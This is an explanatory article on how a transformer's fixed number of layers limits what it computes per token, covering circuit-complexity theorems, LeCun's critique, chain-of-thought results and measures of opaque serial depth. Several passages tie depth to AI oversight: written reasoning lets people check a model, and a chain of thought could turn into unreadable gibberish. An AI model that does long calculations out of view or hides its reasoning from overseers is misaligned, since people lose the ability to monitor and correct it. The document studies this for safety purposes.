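# Fixed computation per token in large language models and its effect on multi-step reasoning and planning

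## What does a language model compute between one token and the next?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a standard model runs its input through the same number of layers, whether the next word is obvious or depends on a long calculation. Critics have argued since at least 2023 that such a system cannot really reason or plan. The usual reply is that a model can use more computation on a harder question by writing out intermediate steps, because each extra token adds another pass through the layers.

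How much a model can compute per token also matters for safety. If a model has to write out intermediate steps to do a long calculation, people can read those steps and check what it is doing. They lose this check if the model can do the whole calculation inside the network.

### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes an example model with 151,936 possible tokens, vectors of 2,048 numbers and 28 layers.

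Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes a weight for every position up to that point, then takes a weighted sum of the information they hold, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from a noun several words back. The second part, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. The output of one layer is the input of the next.

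After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one token. A run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software adds the token to the end of the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is finished.

In the standard design, information can travel up from one layer to the next, or forward from earlier positions to later ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a result from a late layer can therefore reach an early layer only through the token the model has just written. Some deployed models may repeat layers, and Fortune (2026) relayed a claim that OpenAI's Astra does.

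### Total work and serial depth

The total work in a forward pass is the number of arithmetic operations. The serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. The depth can be much smaller than the work. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions of work, but the depth can be just ten, because a machine with enough processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and repeat until one remains after ten rounds.

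Most of the computation in a layer consists of large sums like this one. Each layer therefore performs many operations but has little depth, and the model's depth comes mainly from stacking layers.

A longer prompt adds work of the parallel kind. Every extra token brings another vector, and the model processes the vectors of the prompt side by side through the same stack. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

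depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of each vector, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. Depth is counted in simple operations on two numbers. For a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, a text of 1,024 tokens gives a depth of 80 × (52 + 10 + 17) = 6,320. A text of 1,048,576 tokens, about a thousand times longer, gives 80 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 7,120, which is about 13 per cent more. Over the same range, the number of pairs of positions that attention compares rises about a millionfold.

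Calculations for real models look similar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out an upper bound of 11,662 operations for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, at its maximum text length. Only 340 of those operations come from the length of the text.

Having more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, does not necessarily make a model deeper either. The 28-layer example above has 91 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built an automatic calculator that gives a depth of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for the much smaller Gemma 3 12B.

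Counting operations avoids having to decide what qualifies as a layer, but for most purposes the number of layers is a good enough stand-in. Sheffield and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two across open models, with exceptions such as the Chinese model Kimi-K3. They also found that depth has grown slowly in recent years. The depths of the leading closed models are not public, but Sheffield and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, released in 2023.

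### An example with 80 layers

Suppose a user asks an 80-layer model a yes-or-no question and allows it a single token in reply. This is a direct answer, one the model gives without writing anything first. Whether the prompt is ten tokens long or ten thousand, the longest chain of layer applications leading to the answer is 80.

Now suppose the model may write 1,000 tokens before it answers. Each token goes from the top of the stack back in at the bottom, where the next pass can build on it. The longest chain can now approach 80 × 1,000 = 80,000 layer applications, and it passes through the written text after every 80.

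The figure is an upper limit, because a model may not make good use of each token. A thousand tokens of padding add length without adding useful steps. Each written token also passes little information to the next pass, since a choice among 151,936 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while the vectors in the same model hold 2,048 numbers each. Later passes can use attention to read the much richer vectors from earlier positions, but this information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a chain of steps that never goes through a written token still ends after 80 layers.

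A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes as tokens and reads back before it answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs. According to Sheffield and colleagues, developers have been adding computational depth this way, while the depth of a single pass has changed little.

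Two questions can each call for a single token yet require very different amounts of computation. One is "The capital of France is", a phrase that appears many times in the training data. Another is "Apply this hash function 500 times to the word *apple* and give the first character of the result". A hash function scrambles its input into a short string, and for a well-designed one nobody knows a shortcut through repeated applications, so the 500th needs the output of the 499th. If the model has to answer directly, it has the same 80 layers for both questions, which is roughly one layer for every six applications of the hash. It could still get the character right by luck, or because the answer was in its training data. With a chain of thought, it could at least try to write down the intermediate strings. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, offers a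 way to turn such comparisons into proofs.

### LeCun's objection

The best-known critic on this point is Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. He made the argument in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), the slides for his keynote on 21 July 2023 (MIT, *The impact of chatGPT and other large language models on physics research*, 2023). He wrote that LLMs have a "constant number of computational steps between input and output", and concluded that they "do not really reason" and do not really plan. Humans and many animals, he argued, can carry out chains of reasoning with an unlimited number of steps.

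The following March, LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that the computation behind an answer is the size of the network, "36 layers or 92 layers or whatever it is", multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer. He said this is true whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, whereas people spend longer on harder problems.

LeCun gave his clearest example in a July 2025 conversation that appears in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). An LLM asked to answer yes or no has a fixed amount of computation for its answer. He said this made no sense, because a complicated question requires thought.

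The arithmetic per token increases as the text grows, because attention has more positions to process, so "constant computation" is slightly inaccurate. The number of layers does stay constant in a standard model. That is enough for the yes-or-no example, because a direct answer to a hard question gets no more layers than a direct answer to an easy one.

The conclusion about planning also depends on what planning involves. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal. For LeCun, that involves search, in which the system generates possible actions, predicts their results and looks for a sequence that works. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, made a similar case in 2024, describing LLMs as "static and feedforward" and writing that no amount of scaling would let them perform true planning. One of his examples came from a 2023 talk by Sebastien Bubeck,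 then at Microsoft Research. Bubeck's team gave GPT-4 the equation 7×4 + 8×8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The 4 can be replaced with a 6, but GPT-4 got it wrong.

This is weak evidence for a limit on depth. The total has to rise by 14, which is two more sevens, so the 4 becomes a 6. A large model seems unlikely to run out of layers on three steps this short, and a gap in what GPT-4 had learned seems at least as likely to explain the failure.

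LeCun explains another weakness, brittleness, in terms of training. A model is brittle when it fails on a problem that differs only slightly, or only in length, from problems it solves. In the Fridman interview, he gave the example of an English question that a model answers well until someone replaces a few words with their equivalents in another language, after which the answer is nonsense. He said this happens because training can cover only a tiny part of all possible prompts. He did not attribute the failure to the number of layers, and brittleness alone does not show that a model has too few.

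### The reply, and LeCun's answer to it

LeCun's formula multiplies the size of the network by the number of tokens, and the obvious reply to the objection is that only the size of the network is fixed. One of Newport's readers commented under his post that producing a single token is a feed-forward process, but each token goes back into the input, which creates a loop. A user can tell the model to plan an activity step by step and then follow the plan. In the yes-or-no case, a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before its one-word answer.

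LeCun does not dispute that this adds computation. Speaking to Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology Podcast in 2025, he described chain of thought as getting a model to generate more tokens than it needs, in the hope that it will devote more computation to the question. He said that this works to some extent, which surprised him, but that it is "very limited" and is not real reasoning. He argued that it is inefficient. He compared a system that writes many candidate answers and has a separate component pick the best to writing a program by generating instructions more or less at random and checking which version runs. He also argued that people do not reason in words. Someone who imagines turning a cube by 90 degrees can tell at once, without using words, that it looks the same as before.

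Those objections differ from the one in the 2023 slides. If extra tokens give a model extra steps of computation, the number of layers alone cannot show that it is unable to reason. The argument then depends on how well the model uses the text it writes and whether text is a good medium for reasoning.

In the more recent *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun makes the narrower claim that there is no search in a "pure LLM". He accepts that some systems reason through search, by producing many candidate token sequences and having a second network rate them, but he no longer counts these as pure LLMs. This makes his claim nearly true by definition. It also leaves open whether a single model is searching when it tries an approach in its chain of thought, finds a mistake and starts again.

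## What can a fixed-depth model provably not do in one pass?

Depth is the relevant limit for a model with a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists usually study depth with circuits, asking how the depth required to solve a problem grows with input size.

### Circuits, TC0 and NC1

A circuit is a network of simple gates and wires with no loops. Each gate computes a bit from the bits that reach it, starting with the input bits and ending with the output. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal can pass through on its way to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one circuit for every input length n, and work out how size and depth grow with n.

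In all three relevant classes of problems, the circuits have polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

- AC0 allows AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, and the depth has to be the same for every n.
- TC0 also has constant depth, but it adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1.
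- NC1 allows only gates with one or two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.

In the two constant-depth classes, AC0 and TC0, a longer input gets a wider circuit but not a deeper one. TC0 circuits can still do a lot because their threshold gates can count. AC0 circuits lack these gates and cannot decide whether most of n bits are 1. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) lists several operations that fit in TC0, including adding n numbers, multiplying n numbers, and division.

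Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC1 lie outside TC0, but no one has proved it.

### An example: composing permutations

A permutation of five objects is one of the 120 ways to rearrange them, such as "swap the first and the third". The task is to take a list of n permutations and find the single permutation that has the same effect as applying them all in order.

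A person with a list of 64 permutations would probably combine the first two, then combine the result with the third, and so on. That takes 63 steps, and each step after the first needs the result of the one before. But grouping does not affect the answer as long as the order stays the same, so pairing works as it does for adding numbers. The first round combines 32 pairs at the same time, the second combines 16, and after six rounds one permutation is left. This balanced tree still uses 63 combinations, but its serial depth is six instead of 63.

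Each doubling of the list adds a round, so about a million permutations take 20 rounds. Combining two permutations needs only a small circuit of fixed size, so the problem is in NC1. However, this method does not put it in TC0, because the number of rounds grows with the length of the list.

Some versions of the task can be solved in constant depth. If the five objects sit in a circle and every instruction turns the circle by some number of places, the order of the instructions doesn't matter. A circuit can then add up all the turns at once and take the remainder after dividing by five.

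No constant-depth method is known for composing arbitrary permutations of five objects. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is NC1-complete, which means that one can translate any problem in NC1 into a list of these permutations with almost no extra depth. A constant-depth method for the permutations would work for everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this is true.

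### The theorem about transformers

A transformer resembles a constant-depth circuit, since its number of layers is fixed and a longer text only makes the computation wider. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this resemblance into a theorem. They proved that TC0 contains every problem that a transformer can solve in one forward pass, under two main assumptions:

- The number of layers does not depend on n, the number of tokens in the text.
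- The vector at each position has a number of bits proportional to log n. For a text of about a million tokens, log₂ n is 20, so a vector could have 20 bits, or any fixed multiple of 20.

With this many bits, a vector can point to any position in the text but cannot store the whole text. Earlier work allowed numbers of unlimited precision and concluded instead that a transformer can carry out any computation.

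The proof uses two facts. First, a circuit can replace any function of a short input with a lookup table. An input of 20 bits has about a million possible values, so the table needs about a million rows, roughly the number of tokens in the text. In general, an input of c × log₂ n bits needs n^c rows, which is polynomial in n. The lookup has depth three, with a level of NOT gates, then AND gates that pick out the matching row, then OR gates that produce the output. Second, threshold circuits can add n numbers in constant depth, denoted *a*.

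A layer of the transformer then becomes the following steps:

1. For every pair of positions at the same time, look up the attention weight (depth 3).
2. For each position, add up the weights (depth a).
3. Divide each weight by the total and multiply it by the vector it applies to, again by lookup (depth 3).
4. Add up the resulting vectors (depth a).
5. Look up the output of the feed-forward network (depth 3).

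The total is 9 + 2a per layer. A model with L layers needs a depth of 3 + L × (9 + 2a), where the 3 is the depth needed to turn the tokens into vectors at the start. The formula does not include the length of the text, so the depth stays the same however long the text is. Therefore, if TC0 and NC1 are different, no such model can compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations in one pass.

This circuit would be too large to build for a real model. If each position has a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers, or 32,768 bits, the lookup table for a single vector would need 2^32,768 rows. The theorem limits how depth can grow with the length of the text, but it doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail.

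Later work strengthened this result. A circuit family has a separate circuit for each input length, so a designer could build the right answers into each circuit by hand, even for problems that no computer program can solve. Requiring the family to be "uniform" rules this out, because a simple program must then be able to generate the circuit for any length. Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem already covers uniform TC0, and they later proved it for a stricter form of uniformity. Chiang then extended the stricter version to much higher precision, where the number of bits may grow as any fixed power of n.

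More digits of precision therefore do not take a model beyond TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that constant-depth transformers also stay in TC0 when the length of their vectors grows polynomially with the length of the text. If the precision is constant, as it is on real hardware, they stay in the weaker class AC0.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from parallelism, the same property that made transformers successful. A transformer processes all positions of a training text at once, which makes large-scale training practical. They conjecture that any equally parallel architecture will have a similar limit, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

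### How many layers are enough?

Real texts have a maximum length, so in practice it matters how many layers a given length requires. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can simulate any finite automaton on an input of length n. A finite automaton is a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The permutation task can be done by such a machine with 120 states, one for each possible arrangement.

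The construction uses the balanced tree again. Each symbol acts as a rule that turns the old state into a new one, and these rules can be combined in pairs. As Merrill and Sabharwal recount, Bingbin Liu and colleagues used the idea in 2023 to design shallow "shortcuts" for automata. Those shortcuts needed different weights for each input length and a non-standard transformer. The 2025 construction also works with one set of weights for every length, if the model can repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs.

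For 64 permutations, the formula gives 4 × 6 + 5 = 29 layers. A 32-layer model has enough depth for 64 permutations but not for 128, and an 80-layer model has enough for 262,144. (The introduction to the 2025 paper gives 107 and 440,000, because it leaves out the rounding.)

This weakens LeCun's argument that a model limited to a constant number of steps cannot reason. A task that would take a person 262,143 sequential steps can fit into a single pass through 80 layers. However, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

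Many automata need even less depth. Chiang points out that every problem a finite automaton can solve either is NC1-complete, like the permutations of five objects, or has a constant-depth solution based on counting, like the turning circle. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and suitable position information can solve the second kind for inputs of any length. The number of steps a person needs for a task is therefore a poor guide to the depth it requires.

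Merrill and Sabharwal proved a similar result for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point in a network to another. The model starts with the direct links. It then finds all pairs of points connected by a path of at most two links, then at most four, and keeps doubling the limit. This takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points.

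Besides the layers, the construction behind that result needs n³ blank padding tokens to hold intermediate results, which is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points. In theory, an 80-layer model could handle about 2.1 billion points, but it would need roughly 10²⁸ padding tokens.

To find out whether training reaches these limits, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers to compose permutations. They used the 60 "even" permutations of five objects, which are those made up of an even number of swaps. Each model trained on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 permutations. They recorded the greatest length at which a model was at least 95 per cent accurate, taking the best of several training runs. Some models had between 6 and 24 layers at a fixed width, and others had six layers and different widths.

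Every additional 4.8 layers roughly doubled the number of permutations a model could handle. The theoretical construction needs four layers per doubling, so the trained models came fairly close. According to the fitted line, about 13 layers are enough for 64 permutations and 24 for around 310. Width helped much less, as doubling the length of the vectors added only about seven permutations.

On this task, training found solutions that scale roughly as the theory predicts. But the models were trained on an enormous number of examples of a single clean problem, and ordinary text provides nothing comparable for most problems a language model has to learn.

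### Other problems outside TC0

Some problems probably need far more than logarithmic depth. The table lists several problems outside TC0, with the assumption each result depends on. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n. P is the class it can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time.

| Problem | Task | Assumption |
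|---|---|---|
| Permutations of five objects | Combine a list of them into one | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Boolean formulas | Work out whether a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) is true | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Graph connectivity | Decide whether a path joins two points in a network | TC0 ≠ L |
| Linear equations | Find x with no negative entries such that Ax = b | TC0 ≠ P |
| Horn clauses | Decide whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent | TC0 ≠ P |
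| Satisfiability | Decide whether any choice of true and false values makes a formula true | TC0 ≠ NP |
| General planning | Decide whether any sequence of actions leads from a state to a goal | None |
| The permanent | Compute a certain sum of products from a square table of numbers | None |

Most of these examples come from the 2022 paper, and the formula example is Chiang's. The 2022 paper describes the linear-equation problem only as Ax = b. The argument from P also needs the condition on negative entries, because known methods solve the problem in low depth when that condition is dropped.

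The results in the last two rows do not depend on unproved assumptions. Uniform TC0 lies inside L, and general planning is complete for the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, which is provably larger than L. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside the strictest uniform version of TC0. Transformers fall within that version, so a model with a fixed number of layers cannot compute the permanent exactly for tables of every size.

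The planning result does not prove LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot plan. No known method solves every case of general planning in polynomial time, so people and conventional planning software cannot do it either.

A milder and more relevant version of planning is the Markov decision process, in which actions have uncertain results with known probabilities and the task is to find the best policy. An ordinary program can do this in polynomial time, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot. A step-by-step program would then beat a single pass on large enough inputs, because the single pass lacks the depth. The result does not apply to a model that writes out its steps.

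Proving strong limits on TC0 was still a central open problem in June 2026, according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026). Strong limits were unknown even for threshold circuits of depth three. Progress on related questions has since been very fast. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture (VP ≠ VNP), as Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture states that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits made of additions and multiplications. TC0 is defined by a different kind of circuit, so the proofs do not settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

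### Lower bounds without conjectures

Other research avoids these conjectures by studying how much information a transformer can move from one position to another. Suppose a prompt contains one table of people's mothers and another of people's birthplaces. Finding the birthplace of Ann's mother takes two lookups, and the result of the first determines where to look in the second. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer cannot do this reliably when the tables are large compared with the number of parameters in the layer.

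In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the idea to models with any fixed number of layers. Their task is roughly a chain of L lookups. In the hard cases the tables appear in reverse order, with the table for the last lookup first in the prompt and the starting point at the end. Current LLMs are decoders, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions, so the model has to process the early tables without any information about which entries will matter.

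They proved that a model with L layers can do this only if its vectors grow as a power of the prompt's length. With one more layer, much smaller vectors are enough. If every position could draw on the whole prompt, as in encoder models, rather than only on the text before it, the number of layers would need to grow only with the logarithm of L.

*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) confirms that this was the first unconditional limit for multi-layer decoders at realistic precision, and extends the result to a problem that a very shallow quantum circuit can solve.

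The theorem, however, applies only to prompts far longer than any used in practice. It requires the model's width times its bits of precision to be at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L), where n is the prompt length in tokens and L is the number of layers. For a two-layer model with a width of 2,048 and 16-bit numbers, the product is 2¹⁵ and the power is 1/256, so the prompt must have at least 2^3,840 tokens. An 80-layer model would require a far longer prompt. The result proves that an additional layer can make a real difference, but it does not predict a failure by any existing model.

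### Average performance

Most of the theorems above concern exact solutions. If a problem lies outside TC0, a constant-depth model will get some inputs wrong once they are long enough. It could still be right on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, which would be good enough for most users.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies average performance instead. It defines the ceiling of a task as the highest accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on random inputs. For a long random list of the 60 even permutations, the ceiling is essentially 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing. This result also must assume that TC0 and NC1 are different, because a proof without that assumption would settle whether they are. Running the model a fixed number of times does not help, since a fixed number of constant-depth circuits in a row still has constant depth.

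He and colleagues tested this with small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 elements. When the models had to answer directly, accuracy was high on short lists but fell sharply towards the ceiling as the lists got longer. In models with more layers, this drop occurred at greater lengths.

For composing permutations, then, the limit applies to random lists as well as contrived ones, because every element of a random list affects the result and there is no pattern to exploit. The questions people ask language models are usually much less random. A model may be able to guess the answer from context, recall it, or skip most of the steps, and the limit for such questions is unknown.

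### Measuring the depth of a real model

The theorems describe how depth grows, but they do not give the depth of a particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked out depth figures for the Gemma models using a measure they call opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate result that people can read. In a standard LLM, those readable results are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass.

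To calculate it, they treat the network as a circuit whose gates work on numbers. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. A sum of k numbers therefore has a depth of ⌈log₂ k⌉.

One of their examples is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and an activation function, for a depth of 2. The second needs a multiplication, a sum of four numbers and an activation function, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output needs a multiplication and another sum of four numbers, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 9.

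The same method gives these results for the whole Gemma 3 family at maximum text length:

| Model | Calculated by hand | Automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The automatic figures are 27 to 29 per cent higher because the calculator misses some ways to merge operations. All of these figures are upper bounds, because a network's depth is formally the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function, and finding that circuit is usually not feasible. The definition also limits the circuit's size to a polynomial in the number of parameters, since otherwise a huge lookup table could replace any network at a small depth.

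These figures are useful for comparing models, but they cannot show which tasks a model is unable to do. Proving that a task is beyond a depth of 11,662 requires knowing the task's minimum depth, and the available lower bounds either depend on conjectures or apply only to enormous inputs.

Applying the measure also requires deciding which intermediate results people can understand. If a model passed vectors that nobody could interpret from one reasoning step to the next, instead of tokens, the depth of every step would add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the intermediate results alone, though they acknowledge that this leaves room for judgement.

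Sheffield and colleagues, at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more practical version in November 2026, which they call NLS depth. They replaced the judgement about readability with rules about how developers build and train the model. An output counts as a readable point if it meets these conditions:

- Training on human-understandable material, such as text, code or images, gave the output its initial meaning.
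- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as a different type of data, for example as a code for its internal vectors.

A developer can apply these rules before training starts, which would make the measure usable in decisions about which models to build.

Sheffield and colleagues also consider circuits of up to 10²⁶ more powerful gates, each able to compute any function of two 32-bit values. Under these rules, they calculate that Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490, though the network still has the same 26 layers. Because the figure depends so much on the rules, they recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth.

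No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. In open models, NLS depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those used for each token). Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year.

They also describe a case in which the measure overstates a model's capacity to reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, has an unusually high NLS depth, and about 12,200 of it comes from a repeated normalisation step. Each repetition rescales only 16 numbers and uses no trained parameters, so the step adds many sequential operations but almost no capacity to reason.

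A model can have a low NLS depth and still reason in ways people can't follow. If its chain of thought gradually turns into gibberish during ordinary training, the tokens still count as readable points, so the model's NLS depth stays the same.

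## How does writing out steps change what a model can compute?

A written token carries a result from the model's last layer back to its first. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero, so the number of layers no longer limits the whole calculation.

### The permutations with written steps

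A single pass can combine 64 permutations of five objects only by using a shortcut such as the balanced tree. A model with a chain of thought can instead combine them one at a time. It writes the first permutation, then the combination of the first two, then of the first three, and so on until the 64th token, which is the answer. Five objects have only 120 possible permutations, so each one can have its own token.

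In each pass, the model takes the result it has just written, fetches the next permutation from the list, and looks up their combination in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The number of layers this takes does not depend on the length of the list. In a single pass, the balanced tree takes 29 layers for 64 permutations and 85 for a million. A model that writes out every step can use the same few layers for both lists, but it has to write a million tokens for the longer one.

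To fetch the right permutation, the model has to match the third written step with the third item on the list, which is hard because attention produces averages, not whole numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this with what they call a layer-norm hash. Suppose one position holds the number 3 as the pair (3/10, 1/10) and another holds it as (3/50, 1/50). The model turns each pair (x, y) into the vector (x, y, −x, −y) and scales it to length 1. Scaling removes the denominators, so both positions end up with the same vector. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the numbers are equal, so attention can find the match.

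He and colleagues report that small trained models that wrote out each running result did this task with perfect accuracy at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with unrelated tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about what guessing among 60 permutations would give.

Training on written steps also gives a model more labels to learn from, and these labels, rather than added depth, could explain the improvement. Li and colleagues tested this by training some models to predict every running result without letting them read the results back. Those models mostly stayed at about 20 per cent accuracy, which is chance level for five possible answers, while models with a chain solved the task. In another test, models had to square a number repeatedly, each time taking the remainder after dividing by a prime. Like the repeated hash function, this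 task has no known shortcut, but a one-layer model with a chain could solve it.

### Theorems by number of steps

The general results compare a transformer with a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. A Turing machine can in turn reproduce a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t tokens, using roughly n² + t² steps. The table combines their results with results from Li and colleagues and from the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

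| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can, including the permutation task |
| Proportional to n² | Also whether a path joins two points in a network |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
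| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can |

A chain whose length is logarithmic in the prompt length n does not take a model out of TC0, because a wide, shallow circuit can try every possible chain at once. Suppose the model writes 20 tokens, each a 0 or a 1, after a prompt of about a million tokens. There are only about a million possible chains, and the circuit can check which one the model would have written and read off its answer. With a realistic vocabulary, the number of chains is still polynomial in n but astronomically larger, so 20 extra passes could help a real model a great deal.

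With more steps, the tokens act as a log of the Turing machine's run, each recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the model adds up the earlier moves to get the current position, then attends to the latest token that records a write there.

The proof assumes a slightly idealised transformer, with a modified normalisation step and attention that divides evenly among the best-matching positions. It shows that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal warn, not that training can find them.

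Li and colleagues proved a similar theorem about circuits. A transformer that writes T tokens can reproduce any circuit with T gates, however deep. For each gate, the model looks up the gate's inputs, applies AND, OR or NOT, and writes the result as one token. The construction stores the circuit's wiring in the vectors that mark positions, so it allows a different model for every input length.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to school mathematics in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. They studied bracketed arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime. If TC0 and NC1 are different, a model with a fixed number of layers can answer these problems directly only if its width grows faster than any polynomial in the problem size. If the model writes out its steps, five layers are enough for the expressions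 and four for the equations, and the width does not need to grow with the problem size.

They proved a similar result for dynamic programming, a method that splits a problem into overlapping subproblems and solves each one from the answers to earlier ones. It can find, for example, the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. In this theorem, the model passes each answer back as a vector, rounded to the nearest permitted value, without having to turn it into a word, so the result is not quite about text.

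Feng and colleagues trained models on a million examples of each task at each level of difficulty. Three-layer models trained on worked solutions were almost perfect, even on systems of five equations, where the solutions were about 500 tokens long. Models trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60 per cent, even with five layers.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that the range of problems a model can solve keeps growing as its chain of thought gets longer. For any reasonable chain length r(n) of at least n, some problems cannot be solved in r(n) steps but can be solved in r(n)^(1+ε), however small ε is. The result follows from the classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time, so it does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as TC0 ≠ NC1. However, the proof does not identify any everyday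 problem that needs the longer chain.

### What the steps cost

Solving a problem by writing out steps can require a chain that grows at least in proportion to the input, as Amiri, Huang and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). One of their examples is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. They used a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. One can fix some of the bits so that every head attends to them. If the chain is much shorter than the input, the remaining bits then have no effect on the answer. But changing any single bit changes the parity, so a model with such a short chain must get some strings wrong.

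They proved similar bounds for multiplication, finding a median and finding paths in a network. Parity and multiplication are both in TC0, so a problem can require a long chain in this model even when a shallow threshold circuit can solve it.

Real attention heads can draw on many positions at once. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) used a different simplification, in which only a fixed amount of information about earlier text can reach each new token. They also found that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input for several problems, including deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s. Other problems need much shorter chains. For example, following k references through a table takes about k tokens, however large the table is.

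They then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on three of the problems with inputs of 5 to 101 items. With reasoning off, the model's accuracy fell quickly to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly linearly with input size. This fits the theory, but the models often used more tokens than necessary. For two of the problems, a visible chain of about 200 words was enough at the largest size, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 hidden tokens on some tasks.

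Long chains take a lot of compute because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. After a 1,000-token prompt, each attention head compares about 60 million pairs of positions to generate a chain of 10,000 tokens. For a chain ten times as long, it compares about 5.1 billion pairs, or 85 times as many.

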